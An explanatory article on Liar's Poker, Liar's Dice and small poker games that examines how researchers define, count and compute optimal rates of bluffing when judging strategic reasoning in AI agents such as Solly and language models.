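# Bluffing as a test of strategic reasoning in AI agents: Liar's Poker and similar bidding games

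## Liar's Poker and what its bluffs are supposed to show

Liar's Poker is a bidding game for two or more players. Each player holds a short string of digits that the others cannot see, and players take turns making higher and higher claims about how often a digit appears across all the hands. Bidding ends when everyone else challenges the latest claim. Players may claim digits they do not hold, and good players sometimes do. This makes the game, like its older relative Liar's Dice, attractive to AI researchers who study how software handles hidden information. *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presented Solly, an agent that learned a small version of the game by playing itself and then faced former Wall Street traders. Solly bluffs often. However, a successful bluff does not by itself show that an agent reasoned about its opponent. The agent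 may have worked out what the opponent would believe, or it may have a fixed habit of bidding falsely every so often that happens to work.

People treated skill at Liar's Poker as a sign of wider ability long before any software played it. In the 1980s, bond traders at the New York firm Salomon Brothers played with the serial numbers on dollar bills. In *Liar's Poker*, his 1989 memoir of working there, Michael Lewis recorded their belief that "a good player made a good trader, and vice versa." The only evidence he gives is that everyone on the trading floor took this for granted. In his best-known story, the firm's chairman, John Gutfreund, challenges the trader John Meriwether to one hand for a million dollars. Meriwether proposes ten million instead, and Gutfreund backs out before they play. *Coming of Age Among the Greedheads* (1989), a Los Angeles Times review of the book, reported that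 a Salomon spokesman denied the story, while former executives supported it off the record. Lewis wrote in 1991 that he had heard it from Meriwether himself, among others.

### The rules

In an HxD game, each player receives a hand of H digits, each equally likely to take any of D values. The dollar-bill game is 8x10, because a serial number has eight digits, each with ten possible values. Solly mostly played the 3x3 game, in which a hand is three digits from 1 to 3.

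One player opens with a bid such as "three 2s", which means that all the hands together, including the bidder's own, contain at least three 2s. The turn then passes clockwise, and the next player either bids higher or challenges. A bid is higher if it has a larger number of any digit, or the same number of a higher digit, so "three 3s" beats "three 2s" and "four 1s" beats both. In a 3x3 game, three players hold nine digits between them, so there are 27 possible bids, from "one 1" to "nine 3s".

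A round ends only when every other player has challenged the bid in turn, so a single challenge is enough only in a two-player game. If one of them raises instead, the bidding continues and the earlier challengers rejoin it. This keeps all the players involved, whereas in Texas hold'em most players fold early and leave two to contest the hand. It also makes for long rounds. Dewey and colleagues put the number of possible game states at about 10^18 for the 3x3 game with three players and 10^234 for the 8x10 game with four.

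Once everyone has challenged a bid, the bidder can ask for a count or rebid, which means replacing the bid with a higher one. If everyone challenges the rebid too, the bidder must accept the count. If somebody raises the rebid, play continues and everyone has the right to rebid again, including the player who just did.

At the count, the players show their hands. The final bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is true and pays each opponent one unit if it is false. With three players, the final bidder wins or loses two units, and each opponent wins or loses one. Under the Salomon rules, the final bidder also opens the next round.

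The rebid helps bluffers. Dewey and colleagues point out that a player can make a misleading bid almost routinely. If everyone challenges it, the player moves up to the bid they originally wanted, and if someone raises it, the player has lost very little. The bluff only requires room for another bid between the previous bid and the intended one.

Liar's Dice, unlike Liar's Poker, gives a challenged bidder no second chance. *Approximating Optimal Dudo Play with Fixed-Strategy Iteration Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Hnath, 2012) describes its South American form, Dudo, as a 15th-century Inca game. Each player starts with five dice under a cup, and ones usually count as any face. One challenge from the next player ends the round, whereas in Liar's Poker the whole table has to challenge a bid to stop it. The loser gives up a die, and play continues until only one player has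 dice left.

### One round, and the chance that a bid is true

Take a 3x3 game between Ana, Ben and Cal. Ana and Cal each hold 1, 1, 3. Ben holds 1, 3, 3.

Ana opens with "two 1s", which she already holds. Ben raises to "three 2s", although he has no 2s. Cal has none either and challenges, and so does Ana. If Ben asked for a count now, he would pay two units. He rebids "four 3s" instead. Cal and Ana, who have one 3 each, challenge again, and the round ends because Ben has used his rebid. Ben has two 3s, which makes four in all, so he collects one unit each from Ana and Cal.

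The risk of Ben's bids depends on the six digits he cannot see, since he can see only three of the nine. Each unseen digit matches a given digit with probability 1/3, so the number of matches among the six follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k matches is C(6,k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(6−k), where C(6,k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the six digits match. If a player bids q of a digit and holds y of them, the bid is true when at least q − y of the unseen digits match. The chance of this is the sum of the terms from k = q − y to k = 6.

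For "four of a digit" with none in hand, the unseen digits must supply four, five or six matches. Of the 729 equally likely arrangements, 60 contain exactly four, 12 contain five and one contains six, which makes 73/729, or 10%. A player with three in hand needs only one more. That fails in the 64 arrangements where all six digits miss, so the bid is true with probability 665/729, or 91%. The same sum gives the other cases:

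| Copies in the bidder's hand | "Three of a digit" | "Four of a digit" | "Five of a digit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| One | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Two | 91% | 65% | 32% |
| Three | 100% | 91% | 65% |

The final bidder stands to win as much as to lose, so a bid that goes to a count breaks even if it has a 50% chance of being true. Ben's "three 2s", at 32%, would have lost him about 0.7 units on average if counted, and his "four 3s", at 65%, had an expected gain of about 0.6 units.

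These figures treat the other hands as random, which is no longer quite right once bidding starts, because a bid reveals something about the bidder's hand. Suppose Cal holds one 3 and has to decide whether to believe "four 3s". The table gives a 32% chance that the bid is true. If Cal takes Ben's earlier bid at face value and assumes he holds exactly two 2s, then Ben has at most one 3, and the chance drops to 4/27, about 15%. If Cal decides instead that the 2s were a bluff and that Ben holds two 3s, Ana needs to hold only one more, and the chance rises to 19/27, about 70%. (Both figures ignore whatever Ana's opening bid revealed.) Ben's false bid helps him when it pushes Cal toward the low estimate.

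### Some terms from game theory

Cal's difficulty is characteristic of imperfect-information games, in which each player knows something the others cannot see, such as their own hand. Chess is not one of these games, because both players see the whole board.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in every situation that might come up. Ben's policy for a hand of 1, 3, 3 after a bid of "two 1s" might be to bid "three 3s" 70% of the time, bid "three 2s" 20% of the time, and challenge 10% of the time. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, call a strategy pure if it always picks the same action and mixed if it gives at least two actions some probability. Ben's is mixed, which makes his hand harder to infer from his bids. If he bid 2s only when he held them, or only when he held none, Cal could tell from a bid of 2s whether he had any.

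A best response is the strategy that earns the most against opponents with fixed strategies. In a two-player game against someone who never challenges, the best response is to keep raising until that player has to claim something absurd, and then to challenge. Exploitability measures how much more a best response can win from a strategy than from an optimal one. If the two players take turns to open, optimal players break even over time, whereas a player who never challenges loses close to one unit a round to a best response, which is nearly the most any strategy can lose.

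Players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who never bluffs and an opponent who believes every bid are not in equilibrium, because the honest player could profit by starting to bluff. If that player bluffs too often, the opponent can profit by challenging more. In games like Liar's Poker, equilibrium usually involves some bluffing, at rates that can be calculated for small enough games.

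In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that no opponent can push a player's average result below a fixed value. Dewey and colleagues note that this guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Ana could play her part of an equilibrium perfectly and still lose money because Ben and Cal deviate from theirs.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing copies of itself. Neller and Lanctot describe a simple method based on regret, which is what another action would have earned minus what the chosen action earned. Suppose a copy in Ben's seat asks for a count on "three 2s" and loses two units, when rebidding "four 3s" would have won two. Its regret for not rebidding is four. The agent keeps a running total of these regrets for each action and chooses its next actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. When both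 players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

Solly was trained with a different algorithm, but its feedback was also the units it won and lost. If bidding 2s without holding any wins units, an agent trained this way will do it more often, whether or not it estimates what the player in Cal's seat believes. A well-timed bluff from a self-trained agent is therefore weaker evidence of mind-reading than the same bluff from Ben, although the agent may have learned to track its opponents because doing so wins units.

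### Three meanings of "strategic reasoning"

Saying that a bluff shows strategic reasoning could simply mean that the agent plays well, which its results alone can establish. An agent plays well in this sense if it wins units over many rounds and an opponent playing a best response cannot win much from it.

A stronger claim is that the agent models its opponents, meaning that it estimates what they hold, believe or are about to do, and chooses its move because of that estimate. Lewis admired this ability in the great players. He thought they found the probabilities easy and the other players' faces hard to read, and he imagined them asking whether a high bidder was bluffing or trying to lure them into something foolish. An agent that receives only bids and challenges cannot see faces, so any model it has of its opponents must come from those moves.

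Or the claim may be that the agent can explain its choice correctly. Ben might say afterwards that he wanted Cal to think he had 2s. That intention may have caused his bid, or he may have made it up after the bid worked. Solly's network outputs only probabilities over the legal moves, so it gives no explanations to check. The question arises constantly with language models, because they write out their reasoning as they play.

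Experiments on language models suggest that the three often do not go together. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player betting games, so that no model could have memorised a solution, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. On 27 games that the researchers solved exactly, the frontier models did as well as equilibrium play would. The researchers also had a language model grade the players' written reasoning. In games that demanded it, models tended to win more when they reasoned more about private information or planned further ahead, but reasoning about the opponent brought no such benefit.

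The format may explain some of this, because each match was a single deal against a stranger, which gave the models very little basis for predicting how their opponent would play. When the opponent was a fixed program and the researchers disclosed its strategy, the models earned about 0.7 chips more per game, so they could evidently use knowledge of an opponent when they were given it. Still, the main result shows strong play without much visible help from thinking about the other player.

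Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found nearly the opposite in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, all much less capable than the best models of 2026. They trained probes, simple statistical tools that predict hidden facts about the game from a model's internal activity. In a three-player poker variant, the probes identified an opponent's secret card more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Across all the games, the probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons. The models also used this information poorly, since acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games.

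Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training equally simple predictors on the raw record of play. These predictors came close to the probes on one easy target, the opponent's habitual mix of actions, but stayed near chance on harder ones, so much of the inference does seem to happen inside the model. If so, a model can represent its opponent fairly accurately but fail to use that information in its play and report it badly when asked. Losing would then be weak evidence that the model lacked the information, and its explanations would not reliably show what information it had.

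Counting bluffs does not separate these possibilities either. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked a set of game benchmarks covering seven language models and found bluffing rates from 0.109 to 0.732. A single number for each model, its general propensity to bluff, predicted its further choices at least as well as every equilibrium account the audit tried, so a high bluffing rate looks more like a general tendency than the result of strategic calculation. Some of the recorded moves were also not the models' own, because a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing and the scoring software had silently substituted fixed actions.

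## Defining a bluff and counting it

A bluffing rate depends on what the researchers count as a bluff. In general, a bluff is an action that represents a stronger hand than the player holds. This definition is easy to apply when players make claims about their own cards. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for deception in language models' reasoning, uses a card game called Bluff. A player lays cards face down and claims that they all have a certain rank. The play is deceptive if at least one card has a different rank. The player knows this when making the claim, and anyone can check it by turning the cards over.

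Bids in Liar's Poker are harder to classify because they are about all the hands combined, and the bidder usually doesn't know whether a bid is true. A bid may be false, improbable given the bidder's hand, or misleading about that hand, and it can be any one of these without being the others.

### One round under three definitions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal play another round of the 3x3 game. Ana holds 3, 3, 3, while Ben and Cal each hold 1, 2, 3. Ana opens with "two 1s", Ben raises to "three 2s", Cal to "four 3s" and Ana to "five 3s". Ben and Cal challenge, and Ana asks for a count. The hands contain exactly five 3s, so she collects two units.

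Counting the digits is enough to identify false bids, but the other two definitions need a rule. Here, a bid is improbable if it has less than a 50% chance of being true given only the bidder's own digits. It is misleading if the bidder holds more of another digit than of the one they bid. This assumes that players at this table normally bid their most common digit.

| Bid | Copies in the bidder's hand | False? | Improbable? | Misleading? |
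|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, "two 1s" | None | No | No (65%) | Yes |
| Ben, "three 2s" | One | Yes | No (65%) | No |
| Cal, "four 3s" | One | No | Yes (32%) | No |
| Ana, "five 3s" | Three | No | No (65%) | No |

The bluffing rate is one in four under each definition, but the bluffer is a different player each time.

If false bids are bluffs, Ben is the bluffer, even though his bid had a good chance of being true and fairly represented his hand. False bids are easy to count from the record of a game, but whether a bid is false depends on digits the bidder could not see, so it is weak evidence of what the bidder was trying to do.

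Calling Cal the bluffer avoids this problem, since the 32% depends only on his own hand. But that figure doesn't account for the two bids he had already heard. If he believed both, he would conclude that Ana held at least as many 1s as 3s and Ben at least as many 2s as 3s. Neither could then have more than one 3, so "four 3s" could not be true. Cal's bid was true only because Ana had concealed her 3s.

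Ana's opening bid is the closest to a bluff in the general sense. Her hand is as strong as possible for a bid of 3s and worthless for a bid of 1s, so she signaled strength in a digit she did not hold. But classifying the bid this way requires assuming what the other players infer from it, and they may not all infer the same thing.

An exercise in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters. Six players have five dice each, ones are wild, and one player bids "thirteen 2s". About eight of the other players' 25 dice should match, so the bid implies that the bidder holds five. But if the two previous players bid "eleven 2s" and "twelve 2s", the bidder may conclude that they hold five 2s between them. The other three players' fifteen dice should supply about five more, so a bidder with only three would expect a total of thirteen. The exercise suggests that a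 player who bids thirteen with only three is bluffing. By this arithmetic, the bid could equally be an honest estimate, and it misleads only players who ignore the earlier bids.

*SAGE* (2026), which develops a method for helping language models play games, uses a much stricter standard. It includes a Liar's Dice opponent instructed to be honest, which may bid only as many dice as it holds and must challenge when every legal raise would exceed that number. Under this rule, all four bids in the table are bluffs, including Ana's last one, and so is any bid of four or more in the 3x3 game. A player with three 3s who bids "four 3s" would be bluffing, even though the bid has a 91% chance of being right.

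### Detecting bluffs in a small poker game

Researchers also disagree about whether a bluff requires a particular state of mind. *Learning to Bluff* (2007), an early study of agents that learned to bluff in a card game, describes two views. One is that bluffing is just playing the odds, with a player representing a strong hand to worsen the opponent's odds. The other is that bluffing is purely psychological. *Learning to Bluff* takes the first view, which is convenient for counting bluffs from a record of cards and moves.

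Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, wrote two programs that do this and used them to compare two kinds of learning agent. Leduc Hold'em is a small two-player poker game. Each player receives one private card and bets, then the dealer turns up a public card and the players bet again. A private card that matches the public card's rank makes a pair, which beats any unpaired hand. If neither player has a pair, the higher private card wins. The game is usually played with six cards, but this study used a full 52-card deck.

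One agent learned by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps running totals of regret like those described earlier. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much each action will earn so the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate. The two trained against each other for 100,000 games, without being taught to bluff, and then played 100,000 evaluation games with the policies they had learned.

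The simpler detector scores a hand as four times the rank of the private card plus a number for its suit, and adds 1,000 for a pair. It counts a raise on a score of 32 or less as an attempted bluff, which means a raise on any unpaired card below a ten. (The scores would match this cutoff if a two has rank 0 and the suits are numbered 1 to 4.) It counts the bluff as successful if the opponent immediately folds.

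This threshold seems too high. Eight of the thirteen ranks are below ten, so about 62% of private cards start out as bluffing hands. Before the public card appears, a nine beats at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent might hold, so it is odd to call a raise with a nine a bluff. The threshold affects the results because CFR's attempted bluffs under this detector were most common with sevens, eights and nines.

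The statistical detector is closer to the idea of misleading an opponent. A player who takes action a with hand h is bluffing if two conditions hold:

s(h) < E[s(h′)], where h′ is drawn from μ(h′ | a, pc)

u(h, a) > u(h, a_passive)

Here s is the strength of a hand, and pc is the public context, such as the public card and the betting round. The distribution μ is the opponent's belief about the player's hand after seeing the action, and u is the player's expected winnings. The passive action is a check or a call. For an action to be a bluff, the hand must be weaker than the average hand the opponent would infer from the action, and the action must have higher expected winnings than the passive one.

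Both conditions misclassify some raises. If a player raises only with an ace or a king, an opponent who knows this will expect something between the two. Every profitable raise on a king then counts as a bluff, even though the player raises only with strong hands. The condition on winnings, by contrast, excludes some real bluffs. In an equilibrium, a player who sometimes bluffs with a hand and sometimes checks it must earn the same from both on average, since otherwise the player would do better by always choosing the more profitable one. The detector misses these bluffs because they earn no more than checking.

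Začiragić and colleagues had to simplify the definition because working out the opponent's full beliefs took too much computation. They used the mean and standard deviation of the strength of hands with which players had taken the same action in a given situation, calculated separately for pairs and unpaired hands. A pair counts as misrepresentation if its strength is more than half a standard deviation below the mean for pairs. The same rule applies to unpaired hands, unless more than 70% of the raises came from pairs, in which case any raise with an unpaired hand counts.

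The half-deviation margin makes the detector stricter, but most of the kings in the example above would still fall below the line. A raise on a pair of twos can also count as a bluff, even though the pair beats every unpaired hand. The researchers also used payoffs in place of expected winnings. If those payoffs were the chips won or lost in each game, a raise that worked would be more likely to count as a bluff than one that failed, which would inflate the success rate.

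CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both detectors, and the statistical detector found fewer bluffs by each agent than the threshold detector did. CFR's bluffs succeeded 36% of the time according to the threshold detector and 37% according to the statistical one, compared with 34% and 39% for DQN. The rates are similar, and which agent's is slightly higher depends on the detector. The detectors also differed on how CFR bluffs, with the statistical one finding most of its attempts with fives, sixes and sevens.

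Začiragić and colleagues suggest, based on the similar success rates, that bluffing is a feature of the game and not of the algorithm. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from two agents that trained only against each other. The success rate of CFR's bluffs is the rate at which DQN folded to them, as the researchers recognise, and a different opponent might have folded much more or much less.

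They also attribute CFR's more frequent bluffing to its tendency toward equilibrium, where some bluffing is necessary, but they admit that the training had not converged. Reaching an equilibrium typically takes millions of iterations, and both agents' win rates were still fluctuating. Their version of CFR also learned against DQN instead of a copy of itself, so it is unclear whether longer training would have produced an equilibrium. Because the counts come from two agents that had not finished training, they are poor evidence that CFR in general bluffs more than DQN.

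An earlier version of the experiment, in the bachelor's thesis *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (Začiragić, 2025), found the reverse, with DQN bluffing far more often than CFR. It used the six-card deck and 10,000 training games, and counted any raise on an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. The deck, the length of training and the rule for detecting bluffs all changed between the two studies, so any of them could explain the different results.

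There may also be an error in the thesis. An opponent has to answer every raise, so the number of replies to an agent's bluffs should equal the number of bluffs. The thesis reports roughly 44,000 bluffs by DQN but only about 20,000 replies to them, and more than 40,000 replies to the bluffs of CFR, which supposedly bluffed less. Swapped agent labels in some of the charts would explain this, and might mean that CFR bluffed more in both studies.

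### Why a rebid is not a bluff

No one has yet run detectors like these on Solly's bids, and the usual evidence that it bluffs is how often it rebids. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the agent, states that Solly used the rebid to bluff more than humans did. Its evidence is that Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with 8% for each human.

The same paper gives good reasons to rebid with either a strong or a weak hand. A player with a strong hand can bid one digit to learn what the others hold and then switch to another, which may unsettle opponents by suggesting that the earlier bid was a bluff. A player with a weak hand can escape a losing bid by switching to a digit that the others are less comfortable challenging.

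A player can bluff in the original bid or in the rebid. Suppose Ana holds 3, 3, 3 and bids "three 2s", which has a 32% chance of being true. Everyone challenges, and she rebids "three 3s", which she knows is true. Her original bid was the bluff. Ben holds 1, 2, 3 and also bids "three 2s", which has a 65% chance of being true given his hand. Everyone challenges, so he suspects that the others have few 2s and rebids "four 1s", which has a 32% chance. His original bid was reasonable, but his rebid is a bluff. If he had rebid "three 3s", which has a 65% chance, he might not have bluffed.

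Counting rebids also misses many successful bluffs, because a bluffer often wants an opponent to raise, and a bid that has been raised can't be rebid. The round in the table above had no rebids, so this measure counts no bluffs in it, although it contains a bluff under each of the three definitions.

Opponents also affect the rate, since a player who is challenged more often has more chances to rebid. This could explain some of the difference between Solly and the humans. It would help to know how often each player had the option to rebid, and to break down the rebids by whether the player held three of a kind, two of a kind or three different digits, as Dewey and colleagues already do for win rates. Frequent rebids with three different digits would suggest that Solly was escaping from bad bids, while frequent rebids with three of a kind would suggest that it had started with misleading bids.

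### A better way to count

A researcher with a full record of the hands and bids can measure bluffing directly. Before counting, the researcher should write down the definition of a bluff, including its cutoff and how it treats earlier bids. Repeating the count under a second definition, as Začiragić and colleagues did, is useful for checking whether the conclusion still holds.

The next step is to sort the bids by the bidder's hand and the bidding so far. A player with one of each digit who faces "three 2s" can raise to "three 3s" with a 65% chance of being right. If the same player faces "four 3s", the best available raise has only a 10% chance, so the player must either challenge or bluff. An agent that is often in this second situation may have a high bluffing rate because it has no good bids left.

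Success also varies with the stage of the game. In both Leduc experiments, the agents mostly called bluffs before the public card appeared and mostly folded to them afterwards. In the thesis, neither agent folded to any bluff before the public card. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on when an agent bluffs.

The number of bluffs should also be divided by the number of opportunities to bluff. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em. They defined a bluff as a bet or raise made after the first shared cards were dealt, with less than a 35% chance of winning. They then divided the number of bluffs by all bets and raises made after those cards were dealt. This gives the share of a model's bets and raises that were bluffs, but not how often it bluffed when it had a weak hand.

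The difference can be large. Suppose two players each receive 100 weak hands and 100 strong ones, and both bet on 30 of the weak hands. The first player also bets on all the strong hands, while the second bets on only half of them. Both bluff with 30% of their weak hands, but bluffs make up 23% of the first player's bets and 38% of the second's. The second player therefore appears to bluff more by the usual measure, which is the share of bets that are bluffs.

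Singla and colleagues count attempted bluffs separately from successful ones, which they define as bluffs that make all the remaining opponents fold. They also had a language model read the players' written reasoning to judge whether the players knew their hands were weak. Grok 4 had the best overall bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1, but that score is based on six attempts, four of them successful. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The researchers' standard for full confidence is 20 attempts.

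Success is harder to define in Liar's Poker, where nobody folds. A bluff may succeed because an opponent raises it and takes over the risk. It may turn out to be true when everyone challenges it, which is mostly luck. Or it may help the player win with a later bid, as Ben's false bid of 2s did in the previous section. Counting these outcomes together would hide whether the bluff affected the opponents.

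This sorting requires a lot of data. The 3x3 game has ten distinct hands if the order of the digits does not matter, and a player may be opening the bidding or facing any of the 26 bids that can still be raised. That makes 270 combinations even before counting differences in the earlier bidding, so a match of 100 hands provides enough data only for broad groups, such as three of a kind against a low bid.

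For an agent like Solly, a researcher can measure bluffing more directly by entering any hand and bidding history into its network and reading off the probability of each bluff. During play, however, Dewey and colleagues set all probabilities below 3% to zero, so the network's raw output includes some rare bluffs that Solly would never have made.

Researchers still have to count bluffs by human players and by language models that reveal only their moves. A useful result might look like this example, which uses invented numbers. The player held one of each digit and faced a bid of "three 2s" on 200 turns, and on 40 of them made a bid with less than a 50% chance of being true given that hand. An opponent raised 26 of these bids. Everyone challenged the other 14, and the player then rebid nine times and asked for a count five times, winning once.

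## Working out how often an optimal player would bluff

Knowing that a player bluffed on 40 of 200 turns is not enough to tell whether they bluffed too often or too rarely, because the best rate depends on the stakes, the hands and the rules. Researchers can calculate optimal strategies exactly for small games, but a game can have several that bluff at very different rates, which makes it harder to judge a player's rate against them.

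### The indifference rule

Suppose Ana and Ben are at the end of a poker hand with P units in the pot. Ana knows whether her hand beats Ben's, and Ben does not. She can check, and the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet B units. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or call by matching her bet. If he calls, the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson call this Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*. They solve it with the indifference principle, under which a player whose optimal opponent would mix two actions plays so that both actions earn the opponent the same.

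Ana should always bet her winning hands, so what remains is how many losing hands to bet as well. Let x be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If Ben calls, he gains P + B when she is bluffing and loses B when she isn't, for an average of x(P + B) − (1 − x)B. If he folds, he gains nothing. (This treats the pot as belonging to neither player.) The two are equal when

x = B / (P + 2B)

If Ana bluffs more than this, Ben does best by always calling, and if she bluffs less, he does best by always folding. Ben's calling rate follows from the same argument in reverse. When Ana bets a losing hand, she gains P if he folds and loses B if he calls, whereas checking gains nothing. If he calls with probability c, she is indifferent when (1 − c)P − cB = 0, so

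c = P / (P + B)

If Ana bets the size of the pot, a third of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call half the time. If she bets twice the pot, 40% of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call a third of the time.

To apply the rule, Ana still has to convert it into a share of her losing hands. Friedman (1971) gives the example of a player who has the winning hand 25% of the time and can make a pot-sized bet. That player should bluff with one losing hand in six. In 24 typical hands, the player would bet all six winning hands and three of the 18 losing ones, so a third of the nine bets would be bluffs.

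When Ben plays optimally, he calls just often enough that Ana does no better by betting a losing hand than by checking it. She gains from bluffing through her winning hands, which Ben would never call if she never bluffed. In Friedman's example, where each player puts one unit in the pot, Ana loses 0.5 units a hand if she never bluffs and Ben always folds, and bluffing at the optimal rate halves that loss. An optimal Ben folds to half of all pot-sized bluffs, no matter who makes them.

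If Ana has the winning hand at least two thirds of the time and bets the pot, her best strategy is to bluff with every losing hand, because bluffs will still make up no more than a third of her bets. Ben's best strategy is then to fold every time.

With more than one round of betting, the optimal bluffing rate also changes during the hand. In Ferguson and Ferguson's two-round version with pot-sized bets, a player who bluffs in the first round and gets called should bet again only 40% of the time. If the player starts with a winning hand no more than four times in nine, the formulas imply that five in nine first-round bets are bluffs, compared with one in three second-round bets.

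An agent that bluffs at the right rate can still play badly by bluffing with the wrong hands. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, review two classic games in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. In John von Neumann's version, with a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet with any hand above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check everything between. Bluffs are still a third of all bets, but they must be the worst hands, because a middling hand might win if the player checks. In Émile Borel's version, a player who doesn't bet has to fold, so a middling hand can't win without a bet. The best hands to bluff with are then the strongest ones that aren't worth betting for their own sake.

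### Kuhn poker

In real poker a player rarely knows who has the better hand. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a complete game with this uncertainty, now called Kuhn poker. Each of two players puts in one unit and receives one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. They take turns passing or betting one unit. Two passes or two bets in a row end the round, and the higher card wins. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot.

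Kuhn showed in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that the first player has a family of optimal strategies. In each one, the player opens by betting with the 1 with some probability α from 0 to 1/3, bets with the 3 three times as often, and never bets with the 2. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player calls with the 2 with probability α + 1/3 and always calls with the 3.

These numbers fit the indifference rule. The pot is two units and the bet is one, so bluffs should be a quarter of all bets, or one bluff for every three bets with the 3. The rule also requires the second player to call two thirds of bluffs, which they do by always calling with the 3 and calling with the 2 a third of the time.

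At α = 1/3, the first player bets every 3 and bluffs with a third of the 1s. At α = 0, the first player never opens with a bet, passing even with the 3 in the hope that the second player will bet. Every strategy in the family loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per round to an optimal opponent, which is the best the first player can do. So an agent that never bluffs in this seat may be playing perfectly. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which requires bluffing with the 1 exactly a third of the time after a pass.

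Kuhn also showed that the best bluffing rate depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante (the unit each player puts in at the start). If the bet is even slightly smaller than the ante, the first player has a single best bluffing rate, which is just under a third when the two are nearly equal. If the bet is slightly larger than the ante, the first player should never bluff. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, neither player should bluff.

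### A bidding game with two digits

Liar's Poker has no pot and no folding, so the formulas above do not apply directly. A player either challenges a bid or raises it, and the value of a raise depends on what the other player does next. The smallest bidding games are still simple enough to solve by hand.

Suppose Ana and Ben each hold one digit, equally likely to be 1 or 2. The four possible bids, in ascending order, are "one 1", "one 2", "two 1s" and "two 2s". Ana opens, there is no rebid, and the loser pays the winner one unit.

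First, suppose Ana honestly bids one of whatever digit she holds. If she opens with "one 1", Ben knows she has a 1. He bids "two 1s" if he has a 1 and "one 2" if he has a 2. His bid is true and any higher bid would be false, so Ana loses. If she opens with "one 2" and Ben has a 2, he bids "two 2s" and wins. Ben loses only when Ana has a 2 and he has a 1, because her bid is true and any higher bid would be false. Ana therefore wins a quarter of rounds.

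If Ana always lies by bidding one of the digit she lacks, Ben can infer that she holds the other digit, and she again wins only a quarter of rounds.

Now suppose Ana always opens with "one 2", whatever she holds, and challenges any raise. Ben learns nothing from her bid. If he has a 1, he can challenge, which wins if Ana also has a 1. If he has a 2, he knows her bid is true, so his best option is to bid "two 2s", which wins if Ana also has a 2. He has no better choice in either case, so Ana wins half the time.

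She can also win half the time by bidding two of her own digit. This reveals her hand, but Ben can't use the information. If he has the same digit, the bid is true and any raise would be false. If he has the other digit, he challenges and wins.

| Ana's opening | Rounds she wins against Ben's best reply | Bids a digit she does not hold | Bid is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of her own digit | 25% | Never | Never |
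| One of the other digit | 25% | Always | 50% |
| Always "one 2" | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Two of her own digit | 50% | Never | 50% |

The first and last openings both reveal Ana's digit, but a low bid leaves Ben room to make a higher bid that he knows is true, and a bid of two does not.

By contrast, neither the bluffing rate nor the number of false bids distinguishes good openers from bad ones. Two of these openers never bid a digit they don't hold, yet one wins twice as often as the other. The opener with the most false bids may be optimal or among the worst. Ana could choose at random between the last two openings each round and still win half the time. By varying the odds, she could bid a digit she doesn't hold at any rate from 0% to 50%.

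It remains to prove that half is the most she can win. This only requires a rule for Ben that holds her to it, and Burcsi and Nagy (2014), in *Endgame Strategies and Simulation Results for the Liar's Dice Game*, provide one. If Ana opens with one of the digit Ben holds, he bids two of it. He challenges every other opening, and if she raises his bid, he challenges that as well. Ana's chances of winning, if she makes her best reply to any raise, are as follows:

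| Ana holds | "One 1" | "One 2" | "Two 1s" | "Two 2s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

For example, suppose Ana has a 2 and opens with "one 1". If Ben has a 1, he bids "two 1s", and she challenges and wins. If he has a 2, he challenges and wins. Whichever digit Ana has, no opening gives her more than a 50% chance of winning. Since Ana and Ben can each guarantee themselves half the rounds, the value of the game is zero.

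Ben's rule fails to exploit an honest opener, who also breaks even against it. When Ana opens with "one 1" and Ben has a 2, he challenges and loses, because an honest Ana always has the 1. To win three quarters of rounds against her, he would have to realize that she was honest and bid "one 2" instead. But Ana could then take advantage of him by opening with "one 1" when she had a 2, and she would win every one of those rounds. If he had a 1, she would challenge his false "two 1s", and if he had a 2, she would answer his "one 2" with a true "two 2s". If she also opened with "two 1s" whenever she had a 1, she would win three quarters of all rounds.

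An agent can play the safe rule without knowing anything about Ana, but to profit from her honesty it must correctly estimate how she plays. Equilibrium bluffing is therefore poor evidence that an agent models its particular opponent.

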